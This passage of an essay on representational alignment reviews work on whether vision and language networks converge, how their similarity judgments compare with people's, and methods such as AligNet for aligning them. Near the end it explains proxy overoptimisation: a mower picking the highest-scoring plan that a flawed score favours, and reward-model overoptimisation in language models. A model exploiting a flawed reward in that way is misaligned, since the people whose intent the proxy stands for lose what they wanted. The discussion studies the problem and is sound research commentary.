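Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling. They randomly reassigned the captions to the pictures, repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times to find the score *τ* that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

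or zero if the observed score is below *τ*. An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' pictures and captions. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. After correction, the distances between close neighbours did not match, even though the models increasingly shared the same neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging only on local neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern with video.

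This weakens Huh and colleagues' case less than it may seem, because they relied on nearest neighbours. They reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. But their hypothesis requires much more than agreement about neighbours. Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse does not follow.

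The correction may also remove too much. Shi and colleagues argue that the threshold for the best pair of layers can rise with a network's size fast enough to hide or reverse a trend. Suppose a small network scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.66 with a threshold of 0.55. The raw score rises with size, but the corrected score falls from 0.33 to 0.24. In the LLaMA language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original direction. These results make it unsafe to conclude that networks are not converging globally, but they don't establish that networks are converging.

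### Agreement on categories and on details

A picture's nearest neighbours among 1,024 others may not be very near. If the picture shows a lizard and the collection has only one other lizard, that one will probably be its nearest neighbour in both a vision model and a language model, even if the two models would sort a thousand lizards quite differently. Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours of the original 1,024 items in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for a single neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001.

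In a large collection of captioned photographs, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be another car in the same pose, while the closest match to its caption may describe the same model of car from another angle. Both matches are reasonable. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the overlap between the models' neighbours stayed about the same as the collection grew. They concluded that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. More detailed captions and stronger language models did not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues compare the result to overlapping Umwelten, Uexküll's term for the different worlds he thought animals inhabit.

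Shi and colleagues reply that the drop comes at least partly from a change of scale. Ten neighbours are about 1% of the original collection but less than a millionth of the larger one, so a match now requires agreement about much smaller differences. The test is indeed stricter, but that can't fully explain the drop, because Koepke and colleagues also compared models that learned from the same medium, such as two vision models, and their overlap remained stable as the collection grew. Vision models apparently share fine detail that language models don't learn from captions.

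With 1,024 items, neighbourhoods are so large that the agreement cited for the Aristotelian hypothesis may mean only that both networks separate animals from buildings. Koepke and colleagues also found that stronger language models matched vision models more closely, but this improvement levelled off among recent models and was much weaker when they searched a million items instead of 1,024. If that holds for other collections of items, more capable language models won't necessarily become more like vision models in detail.

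### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison did not separate two differences between its measures. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole collection and depends on the sizes of the similarities. A low corrected CKA score could therefore mean that networks differ in the large-scale arrangement of items, or only in the distances between them.

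To separate these possibilities, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. It can be built by linking the two closest items, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair already connected. A tree of *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two trees share. In the lizard example, the trees for people and the model both link the lizard to the dog and to the leaf, so they score 1, although people and the model disagree about which link is shorter. With only three items, unrelated trees would share 2/3 of their links on average.

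You et al. compared the same 204 pairs of models and corrected the scores by shuffling. All the pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more. The rank correlation between tree overlap and nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are related, globally as well as locally.

They then gave less credit for a shared link if the two networks disagreed about its length. After adjusting for overall scale, a link with lengths *d*₁ and *d*₂ counted as

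e^(−|ln(*d*₁/*d*₂)| / *τ*),

where *τ* now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. For a link 10% longer in one network than in the other, this is 0.91 when *τ* = 1, 0.39 when *τ* = 0.1 and almost zero when *τ* = 0.01. The results for neighbours and trees were very similar.

| Tolerance *τ* | Neighbour score that remained | Tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
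| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores, but the improvement with capability also faded as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. Differences in distance of roughly 10 to 20% would produce scores like those in the first two rows, so the agreement on distances may be better than it sounds. Such differences can still matter a great deal in an embedding space where an item's tenth neighbour is only slightly closer than its hundredth.

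The tree is also less global than it looks. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1, which explains much of the 0.968 correlation. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, so there is some agreement beyond nearest neighbours, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it increased with model size.

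Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation of why networks might have the same neighbours but different distances. In their model, the similarity of two items depends on the attributes they share. Suppose a lizard shares "animal", "green" and "scaly" with a snake but only "animal" with a dog. A network that gives each attribute one point scores the snake 3 and the dog 1. A network that gives "animal" four points and the others one each scores them 6 and 4. Both put the snake closer to the lizard, but the snake's score is three times the dog's in the first network and only one and a half times in the second. If the weights differ too much, the neighbours change as well. For example, a network that gives "green" more points than "animal" puts a leaf, which shares only "green" with the lizard, closer to it than the dog.

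Some of the disagreement may also be noise from limited data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than rare ones. Larger training sets should reduce this noise, but they won't make two networks give the same weight to "green" if their training rewards different things.

### What shared structure leaves open

Ramidi and Scharp accept that different networks share a good deal of structure but reject the Platonic explanation. They review a study in which Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures to category names without any examples of correct matches, much as Kawakita and colleagues matched colours. The method classified 51% of pictures in a ten-category collection correctly, compared with 10% by chance. Ramidi and Scharp argue that such results could reflect conditions common to all our data. People decide what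 to photograph and what to write about, and they all live on Earth with similar brains and bodies. A network trained on people's pictures and another trained on their sentences might therefore converge on human habits of selection.

The macaque recordings suggest that human culture doesn't fully explain the similarity, because macaques don't learn from human language. But macaques have eyes and brains much like ours, so the recordings are weak evidence that a very different perceiver would arrive at the same structure. Recordings from bats or electric fish would be a better test.

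In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that similar structure doesn't settle what a network represents. A state that is active for lizard photographs might stand for lizards, for small green things, or for pictures that people tend to label "lizard". Two networks could have identical tables of distances under any of these descriptions. This is the disjunction problem that Fodor raised about frogs and flies. Landau and Keren suggest studying what later parts of the network do with a state, since how the state is used may help determine what it means.

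They also distinguish two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest reading is that networks are learning the same statistical patterns underlying their data, and the stronger one is that they are discovering the structure of reality itself. Measures of alignment can support the modest reading, but the stronger one needs independent evidence that the shared representation is accurate, because two networks that learned from the same mislabelled pictures may agree completely and both be wrong.

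### Which properties matter to people and to networks

Networks could become more like each other without becoming more like people. If a second model gave the same ratings as the model in the lizard example, both would pick the dog as the odd one out, and both would disagree with people. The Platonic hypothesis extends to brains only if they share the representation that networks are approaching. If they do, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues, the factors that make networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

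A single score for how similar a network is to people can hide large differences. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties behind people's and networks' judgments. They used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices people made about pictures of 1,854 objects. They also calculated 20 million choices for VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, from its embeddings of 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

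For each set of choices, they looked for a short list of dimensions that could predict it. Every object got a score of zero or more on each dimension, and the method favoured solutions in which most scores were zero. This makes the dimensions easier to interpret, because an object can't have a negative amount of "animal" that cancels out something else. The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Because people's judgments vary, there is a limit to how well any model can be expected to predict them, called the noise ceiling. The human dimensions accounted for 91% of the variation that could be explained within that limit.

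The correlation between the two tables of similarities was 0.55, which suggests moderate agreement. But most of the human dimensions were semantic, that is, they concerned what an object is or what people know about it, such as whether it is food. Far more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as roundness or greenness, or a mixture of visual and semantic. Two raters classified the dimensions without knowing which came from people. Four other networks showed the same visual bias.

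Even dimensions that looked the same could differ in detail. People scored animals consistently high on an animal dimension, but the closest dimension in the network gave some animals very low scores and gave cages and mesh high ones, perhaps because animals often appear behind bars or wire in the training pictures. People and the network also often picked the same odd one out for different reasons. Both might separate a leaf from two dogs, people because dogs are animals and the network because the leaf is green. The difference would show only in tests with other objects, such as a green toy or a lizard.

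VGG-16 dates from 2014 and learned only to label pictures. Mahner and colleagues found a smaller visual bias in CLIP, which learns from captions, so richer training may make a network's judgments more semantic. The method also takes a network's similarities directly from its embeddings, where every number counts in proportion to its size. A network might encode that lizards are animals but give that information little weight, just as ResNet-50 could use shape but usually relied on texture.

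In a more controlled comparison, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*) trained networks with the same design on the same pictures. Some learned to name the categories in a picture, and others learned to predict a language model's embedding of its caption. The networks trained on captions predicted people's similarity judgments better. Since the design and the pictures were the same, the difference must come from what the networks had to learn. This may not be surprising, because the people who wrote the captions had already chosen which parts of each scene were worth mentioning.

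### Vision-language models as judges of similarity

Researchers can also ask a model directly which things are similar. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and colleagues that collected odd-one-out judgments about the 1,854 objects from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The dimensions underlying the models' judgments were easy to interpret and strongly aligned with those underlying people's. A model's answers can draw on everything it has learned about what people say, so they may be more human-like than its image encoder's embeddings.

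In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the visual similarity of pairs of rocks from 1 to 9. The 360 photographs, showing 12 examples of each of 30 rock types, make 64,620 pairs. They used each model's ratings to build an eight-dimensional map that placed similar rocks close together. They then rotated and stretched each map to fit human dimensions such as lightness and grain size, and measured the correlation along each dimension.

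This can reveal similarities that comparing whole tables misses. Suppose two judges agree on how light and how coarse every rock is, but one cares mainly about lightness and the other mainly about coarseness. Their similarity ratings may correlate poorly because of this difference in emphasis, which stretching the map removes.

| | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | CLIP (EVA02) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
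| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Red or green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average of all eight | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The vision-language models, which rated pairs of pictures, were closest to people, followed by CLIP and, last, the classifier ResNet-50. GPT-4o did poorly on hue, but the correlation rose to 0.80 when Sanders and colleagues gave its map ten dimensions instead of eight. The model's ratings had reflected hue, but eight dimensions were too few to capture it. A low score on one dimension can therefore result from the method of analysis.

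The researchers also tested whether the maps could predict how people classify rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten types. The standard theory that Sanders and colleagues used assumes that people compare a rock with examples they remember, and that similarity falls off exponentially with distance on the map. If a rock is at distance 1 from a remembered granite and distance 2 from a remembered basalt, and nothing else matters, the probability of answering "granite" is

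e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.14) = 0.73.

The theory accounted for 89.5% of the variation in people's answers when it used distances from GPT-4o's map, and 83.5% when it used a map from people's own similarity ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings act as a less noisy version of human perception. Most pairs of rocks had received only one or two human ratings, so the human map was imprecise. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o perceives rocks in a more human way than people do. When the researchers added five further properties that people had rated and allowed the weight of each dimension to vary, the gap almost disappeared, with 92.8% for GPT-4o's map and 92.1% for the human map.

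GPT-4o may also have had an advantage that has little to do with perception. If it recognised some of the rocks and rated two granites as similar because both were granite, its map would already contain part of the classification that people were learning. Qwen2.5-VL matched the human dimensions slightly better than GPT-4o on average, but its map accounted for only 75.7% of the variation in people's answers, so a close match on individual dimensions doesn't guarantee that a model will predict what people do. Sanders and colleagues warn that a model could produce a similar map by a different process, and that they tested only rocks.

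People's averaged judgments are also more orderly than any one person's. Simkova and colleagues had 63 people arrange 100 pictures of scenes so that similar ones were close together, and do the same with written captions in another session. The correlation between the average arrangements for pictures and captions was 0.78, so sight and language produced much the same structure at the group level. Between individuals, the average correlation was only 0.16. Some of this difference is noise in placing items on a screen, but some probably reflects real differences between people, which averaging removes. A model that closely matches the average may therefore poorly predict how a particular person sees a scene.

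There is less evidence about change over time. Among the models that Sanders and colleagues tested, larger ones agreed better with people, with some exceptions. VGG-16 and GPT-4o were released ten years apart, but researchers tested them with different pictures, tasks and measures, so the studies can't be combined into a trend. Greater capability doesn't reliably indicate greater similarity to people either, since blurring the input made a CLIP-type model's mistakes more like people's but lowered its accuracy. To measure a trend, researchers would need to have successive models, including current ones such as GPT-6 Astra, make the same similarity judgments, and compare each model's results with the noise ceiling. They could do this without access to a closed model's embeddings, because the odd-one-out task requires only an answer.

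## Can the difference between human and machine representations be reduced?

Making a model more capable doesn't reliably make it more like people, but training it on human judgments can. Most attempts to reduce the difference change the network, for example so that it represents a lizard as closer to a dog than to a leaf. Some researchers instead change the labels that networks learn from, or teach people concepts that a machine already has.

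### Training on human odd-one-out choices

Vision models often capture which breeds of dog look alike but miss broader relations, such as that dogs and fish are both animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that one standard classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. They developed a method, AligNet, to correct this. The main obstacle was a shortage of human data, since THINGS, the collection of odd-one-out choices that Mahner and colleagues also used, has only one picture of each object. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained a teacher network to imitate these choices and used it to label millions of new examples for other networks.

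The teacher was SigLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions. The researchers left the network itself unchanged and learned a matrix *W* and a list of numbers *b* that turn each embedding *x* into *Wx* + *b*. Suppose the new embeddings give similarities of 2 for lizard and dog, 1 for lizard and leaf, and 0 for dog and leaf. The probability that the teacher picks the leaf as the odd one out is then

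e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665.

It picks the dog with probability 0.245 and the lizard with probability 0.090. Training adjusted *W* and *b* to bring such probabilities close to those for people. Because a single choice doesn't show how sure the person was, a statistical model estimated the human probabilities from the whole collection. A penalty discouraged *W* from doing much more than rescaling the embeddings, which helped preserve SigLIP's existing information about close neighbours. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, not far below the noise ceiling of 66.7%.

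The teacher then sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters. The researchers drew ten million sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each set. These probabilities are called pseudo-labels because they come from a network instead of a person.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned several other networks, the students, to reproduce the pseudo-labels. In simplified form, the loss for one set of pictures is

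Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each choice and *q* the student's. If a student swaps the probabilities for the leaf and the dog, the loss is 0.665 × ln(0.665/0.245) + 0.245 × ln(0.245/0.665), or about 0.42. It is zero if the two networks agree. Another penalty kept each student's internal numbers close to their original values.

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of choices, called Levels, from 473 people. The set covers broad differences between categories, fine differences within a category, and the boundaries between categories. The table gives the range of scores across the networks. Guessing would score 33.3%.

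| The three pictures show | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
| Three examples of one category | 46.04–57.72%, with one network at 62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Two examples of one category and one of another | 70.37% to over 90% | Up to about 93% | 89.21% |

Before fine-tuning, the weakest network barely beat chance on broad differences. Afterwards, every network scored higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other.

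A network can beat the human score simply by predicting the most popular answer, because the two scores measure different things. Five people judged each set of pictures. A network's score is how often it matches their majority, while the human score is how often one person matches the majority of the other four. Suppose 70% of people would pick the leaf and 30% the dog. A network that always picks the leaf will match the majority of five people 84% of the time. A randomly chosen person will match the majority of four others only 61% of the time, if ties are broken at random, because that person sometimes picks the dog. The human score of 61.92% is therefore not an upper limit, and the fine-tuned networks may still be well short of the best possible score.

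Like the fine-tuning, Levels uses ImageNet pictures and the odd-one-out task, so it is a fairly easy test of whether the improvement generalises. But the students also came closer to people in experiments where participants had rated similarity on a scale or arranged pictures on a screen. In one case the correlation with people rose more than 14-fold, though it must have started below about 0.07, since a correlation can't exceed 1. The students also became unsure about the same sets as people. For broad differences, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18.

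On Levels, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned from text as well as pictures, scored about the same as or slightly higher than the better vision models did before fine-tuning, but well below the fine-tuned networks. Google has since released newer models, and we can't infer from this comparison how they would do.

### Does it make the networks more useful?

Making networks' representations more like people's also helped with ordinary classification. In one-shot tests, a network sees a single labelled example of each category and then has to classify new pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran these tests on ten collections of pictures, and performance improved in 32 of 40 cases. DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of pets rose 2.7-fold. A network that has to learn "animal" from one picture of a lizard will do better if it represents lizards as closer to other animals than to leaves.

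All the fine-tuned networks also performed better under distribution shift, when the data a network is later given differs from the data it learned from. In the tests, a category contained different kinds of thing during training and testing, as if a network learned "dog" from terriers and then had to recognise poodles. The networks also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are harder for networks than for people.

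Some of these gains may come from the teacher's earlier training on captions rather than from human choices, especially for students previously trained only on ImageNet. The changes still brought the networks closer to people. In a further study, when a fine-tuned network disagreed with a comparison network that lacked the human information, every participant agreed with the fine-tuned network more often.

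### Similarity depends on what else is there

AligNet gives each picture a single embedding, so the similarity between two pictures is fixed, but people's judgments of similarity can change with the options they are given. Amos Tversky (1977) asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% said Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% said Sweden and 60% Hungary. A fixed set of distances puts either Sweden or Hungary closer to Austria, so it can't predict the more popular answer both times.

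In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) tried to build this flexibility into a network. In one of their examples, three pictures show a dog, a canoe, and a horse pulling a cart. A network with fixed similarities picked the dog as the odd one out, because the other two pictures show vehicles. When the context was a picture of a deer, people picked the canoe, because the other two contain animals.

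To see how a network could do this, suppose it gives each picture one number for "animal" and one for "vehicle". The dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the horse and cart (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives the cart a similarity of 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of "animal", the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.2, and the canoe becomes the odd one out. In general, the similarity of pictures *i* and *j* in context *c* is

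*x*ᵢᵀ *A*_c *x*ⱼ,

where a small added network computes the table of weights *A*_c from the context picture.

Born and colleagues used about a million human judgments for training and 125,710 for testing. They compared each original network with a version that had learned a single fixed adjustment from the training judgments and another whose weights also changed with the context.

| Network | Original | Fixed adjustment | Adjustment for context |
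|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Image classifier | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| Image classifier with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Using context added 7 to 10 points to the result of the fixed adjustment. AligNet still made a large difference to the image classifier, but it made almost no difference to SigLIP once SigLIP had learned from the new judgments.

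The test by Born and colleagues probably exaggerates the benefit of context. Participants saw a central picture, such as the deer, surrounded by eight others, and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers combined those two with an unchosen picture and counted the unchosen one as the odd one out, though the participants never did an odd-one-out task. The correct answer therefore depended on the central picture, which the versions without context were not given. A fairer comparison would use a fixed embedding to find the picture least similar to the central one. As Born and colleagues acknowledge, two pictures can also resemble the central one for different reasons without resembling each other. Tversky's result is better evidence that context matters, though it doesn't show how much a network would gain from it.

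### Labels based on what people can see

Some of the difference between networks and people comes from the labels. The ImageNet category "tiger cat" contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). In another collection, Open Images, the label "brown bear" covers a live bear, a teddy bear, a cartoon and someone apparently wearing a bear costume.

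Fausto Giunchiglia's group in Trento traces such problems to a confusion between two kinds of concept. A substance concept is an ability to recognise something on different occasions, which a person builds up from partial views. A classification concept is the meaning of a word, which people use to describe and reason about things. It can include properties nobody can see, such as the species of wood in a koto, a Japanese stringed instrument. Giunchiglia and Bagchi argue that most computer vision systems classify objects by properties taken from language, although recognition depends on visible properties.

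The mapping between the two kinds of concept is many-to-many, as with the koto, so one annotator may label a picture "guitar" and another may label a similar picture "stringed instrument". Both labels are correct, but a network trained on them has to treat the pictures as different.

The group's solution is to define categories by genus and differentia, as Aristotle did. A triangle is a plane figure (the genus) with three straight sides (the differentia). For pictures, both have to be visible. Taut strings distinguish stringed instruments from other instruments. Six strings then distinguish guitars from kotos, which have thirteen, and a cable socket distinguishes electric guitars from acoustic ones. Annotators answer questions about these properties, and names are attached afterwards.

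In *Towards Visual Semantics*, Giunchiglia and colleagues tested whether a program could learn such a hierarchy from a person without being told any names. The program stored short stretches of video as embeddings and treated two objects as having the same genus if any view of one was close enough to any view of the other. It then looked for views that distinguished them. A user sometimes told it whether two objects shared a genus and whether they were different, and the program adjusted its threshold for closeness. The test used 100 videos of ten objects against a blank background, including two wallets that differed only in the card they held. The program learned to recognise the genus about equally well however often the user helped, but it needed more help to tell individual objects apart. The hierarchy had only two levels, so the experiment is only a demonstration.

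Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, applied the method to 3,660 ImageNet pictures of musical instruments. They judged only about a third to be good examples, mainly because most of the others showed several objects. One picture labelled "acoustic guitar" was of a birthday cake. They then asked one group of eight people to sort 450 of the pictures by visible properties and another group of eight to sort them by name. Among those who sorted by name, one person put 162 pictures under "stringed instrument" and another put none. Among those who sorted by properties, the number under "with taut strings" ranged from 46 to 133. Across categories, the standard deviation averaged about 15 pictures for properties and 21 for names. These figures compare only how many pictures people put in each category, so two people with equal totals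 may have chosen different pictures.

In a later experiment, *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (Diao and Giunchiglia, 2026) measured agreement on individual pictures, using 1,200 pictures in 12 categories of birds, vehicles and instruments. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In batches of 50 pictures, alpha was 0.912 when annotators saw only names, 0.937 when they saw the names in a hierarchy, and 0.974 when the hierarchy gave visible properties. The hierarchy alone therefore accounted for about two fifths of the improvement. The method with visible properties took 5.5 minutes per batch instead of 4.1.

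Agreement was already above 0.9 and there were only 12 categories, so there was little left to improve. It is unclear how well the method would work for thousands of categories, or for those whose members have no visible feature in common, such as gifts. People who follow the same instructions tend to agree even when the instructions don't suit the eventual user. Whoever writes the hierarchy decides, for example, that the number of strings matters more than the colour of the wood. Giunchiglia and colleagues accept that no such hierarchy is universal. The method makes the designer's purpose explicit, but a user with a different purpose still needs different labels.

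### Teaching people the machine's concepts

People can also learn from machines. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that taught itself by playing against itself. They compared the positions that followed from its preferred moves with those that followed from worse ones, and searched its embeddings for a direction *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻,

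where *z*⁺ is the embedding of a position on the better line and *z*⁻ of one on the worse line. The direction serves as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if examples of it could teach a weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the right moves, and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better the second time. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The concepts had no names, and each grandmaster had to infer them from examples. Even so, this is some evidence that experts can learn distinctions a machine discovered. Chess is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are fixed and a stronger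 program can check every move.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) propose inventing words for such concepts. They added a new word to a language model and trained only its embedding. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. This showed that a new word can control a model, but not that it can teach people an unfamiliar concept, because people already had words for both ideas. The group later found that some existing words affected a model's answers much as the invented ones did, although people saw no connection in meaning.

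Many features of vision models are hard for people to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used a method that breaks embeddings down into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. They showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature, then asked them to click where it would appear in a new picture. On a scale where chance is 50, the typical score was 86 for a classifier trained on labels, about 80 for the newer models CLIP and DINOv3, and 71 for SigLIP and DINOv2. When people described the features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's, but their descriptions of these agreed least with one another.

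Colin and colleagues suggest that some newer models may succeed partly because they have "superhuman" features that people can't easily understand. But features that spread over much of a picture were also harder to locate, and people may still be able to understand these. Models whose broad similarities were closer to people's tended to have more understandable features (the correlation was 0.84 on THINGS and 0.71 on Levels), though with only six models the second correlation could easily be due to chance. Training like AligNet's might therefore make features easier to understand, but none of the six models had received it.

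### What human likeness costs

Copying people can make a machine worse at a task. David Silver and colleagues (2017) trained one network to predict expert Go players' moves and another, AlphaGo Zero, only by having it play against itself. The first predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after a day of training. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision models and found that the models most and least like people learned better from a few examples than those in between. So a model doesn't have to resemble people to learn efficiently, and making a model that is very unlike people slightly more like them may not help.

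Training on human judgments can also remove useful detail. A network can't learn from THINGS how two lizards differ, because the dataset has only one picture of a lizard. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe earlier work that compared two adjustments, one of which protected close neighbours. The other matched people slightly better but did worse on other tasks. AligNet penalises large changes to prevent this loss of detail, but that may not always work, since 8 of the 40 one-shot cases did not improve.

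There are also distinctions that people can't make at all. Ryan Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Given photographs of a man's retina and a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time, although eye doctors had not known that such photographs revealed sex. If people had to pick the odd one out of three retinas, sex would play no part in their choices. If a network were trained only to reproduce those choices, nothing in its training would favor keeping the distinction.

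The result also depends on which people a network copies. For Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 50 who were fluent in English and not colour-blind. This makes the data more consistent but leaves out colour-blind people who see some colour differences that others miss. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgment has flaws a technical system may be better off without.

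Averaging people's choices also hides consistent differences between them. Suppose half of the participants always group a tomato with an apple, because both are fruits, and the other half always group it with a carrot, because both go in salads. A network trained on their combined choices will learn that the two answers are equally likely, just as it would if everyone were unsure. It will then be right about half the time for each person, even though each person is perfectly predictable. To do better, it would need information about whose choice it is predicting and how that person sees things, which would take a lot of data, as Kawakita and colleagues' estimate for colours suggests.

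## What does the gap mean for AI systems that must act on human concepts?

A network that groups things the way people do may still act on them in ways people would hate. Representational alignment concerns how a system represents something, such as a lizard. Value alignment is the degree to which the system pursues what people intend or value, including in how it treats the lizard. Engineers can improve one without improving the other, but a system that follows human instructions needs a good deal of both.

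### Shared concepts and shared goals

Suppose a park manager wants a robot mower to cut the grass beside the hiker's trail without hurting any lizards, and an exotic pet dealer owns another robot that catches lizards to sell. Either robot may have the manager's concept of a lizard or a different one, such as "thing that moves on its own".

| | Same concept as the manager | Different concept |
|---|---|---|
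| Same goal as the manager | The mower recognises lizards and stops for them | The mower stops for anything that moves on its own |
| Different goal | The dealer's robot recognises lizards and catches them | The dealer's robot catches anything that moves, mostly beetles |

The dealer's robot catches more lizards if it shares the manager's concept, because it doesn't waste time on beetles. Shared concepts therefore don't guarantee shared goals. A mower that stops for anything that moves treats lizards, frogs and beetles alike, though the manager doesn't. On a warm day it still does what she wants, because lizards run away from it. So a system can serve people's values without representing the world as they do.

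That mower can fail on a cold morning, because lizards depend on outside warmth and a cold one may sit still while the mower runs over it. The mower is still meant to avoid the same thing as before, but "thing that moves on its own" no longer identifies the lizards.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The mower on a warm day shows that this claim is too strong for a single task in familiar conditions. It is more plausible for a system that must follow many different instructions in places its designers never saw, because nobody can check in advance where each substitute concept will fail.

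### When 98% agreement protects nothing

The manager gives her instruction in human concepts, and the mower acts on its own nearest equivalents. Even if the two nearly always agree, a small difference between them can determine which plan a system chooses when it searches for the best one.

Suppose the mower's software scores 1,000 plans on how safe they are for lizards, and the manager would agree with its assessment of 980. The other 20 plans start at dawn in cold weather. She would reject them, but the software gives them its highest scores because almost nothing moves at that hour. A plan picked at random would be a bad one 2% of the time. The software picks the plan with the highest score, so it will always pick one of the 20, even though the manager would agree with 98% of its assessments.

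Searching more widely makes this worse. If 2% of possible plans are bad in this way and outscore all the good ones, the best of *n* randomly generated plans is bad with probability

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 2% for one plan, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. The kind of error matters too. If the software had wrongly rejected 20 safe plans, the manager would have lost little, since it would probably have found another safe one. An average over random plans can't distinguish these cases. It would be more informative to check the plans that the system ranks highest.

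Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured a similar effect in language models. They used a reward model, a network that scores answers, as a stand-in for human judgment, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then used an imitation's scores to select a language model's answers or to train the language model. The stand-in's scores for these answers rose at first but fell with enough selection or training, even as the imitation's scores kept rising. Because the stand-in was a network, the experiment doesn't show how soon people's own ratings would start to fall.

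### Ontological crises

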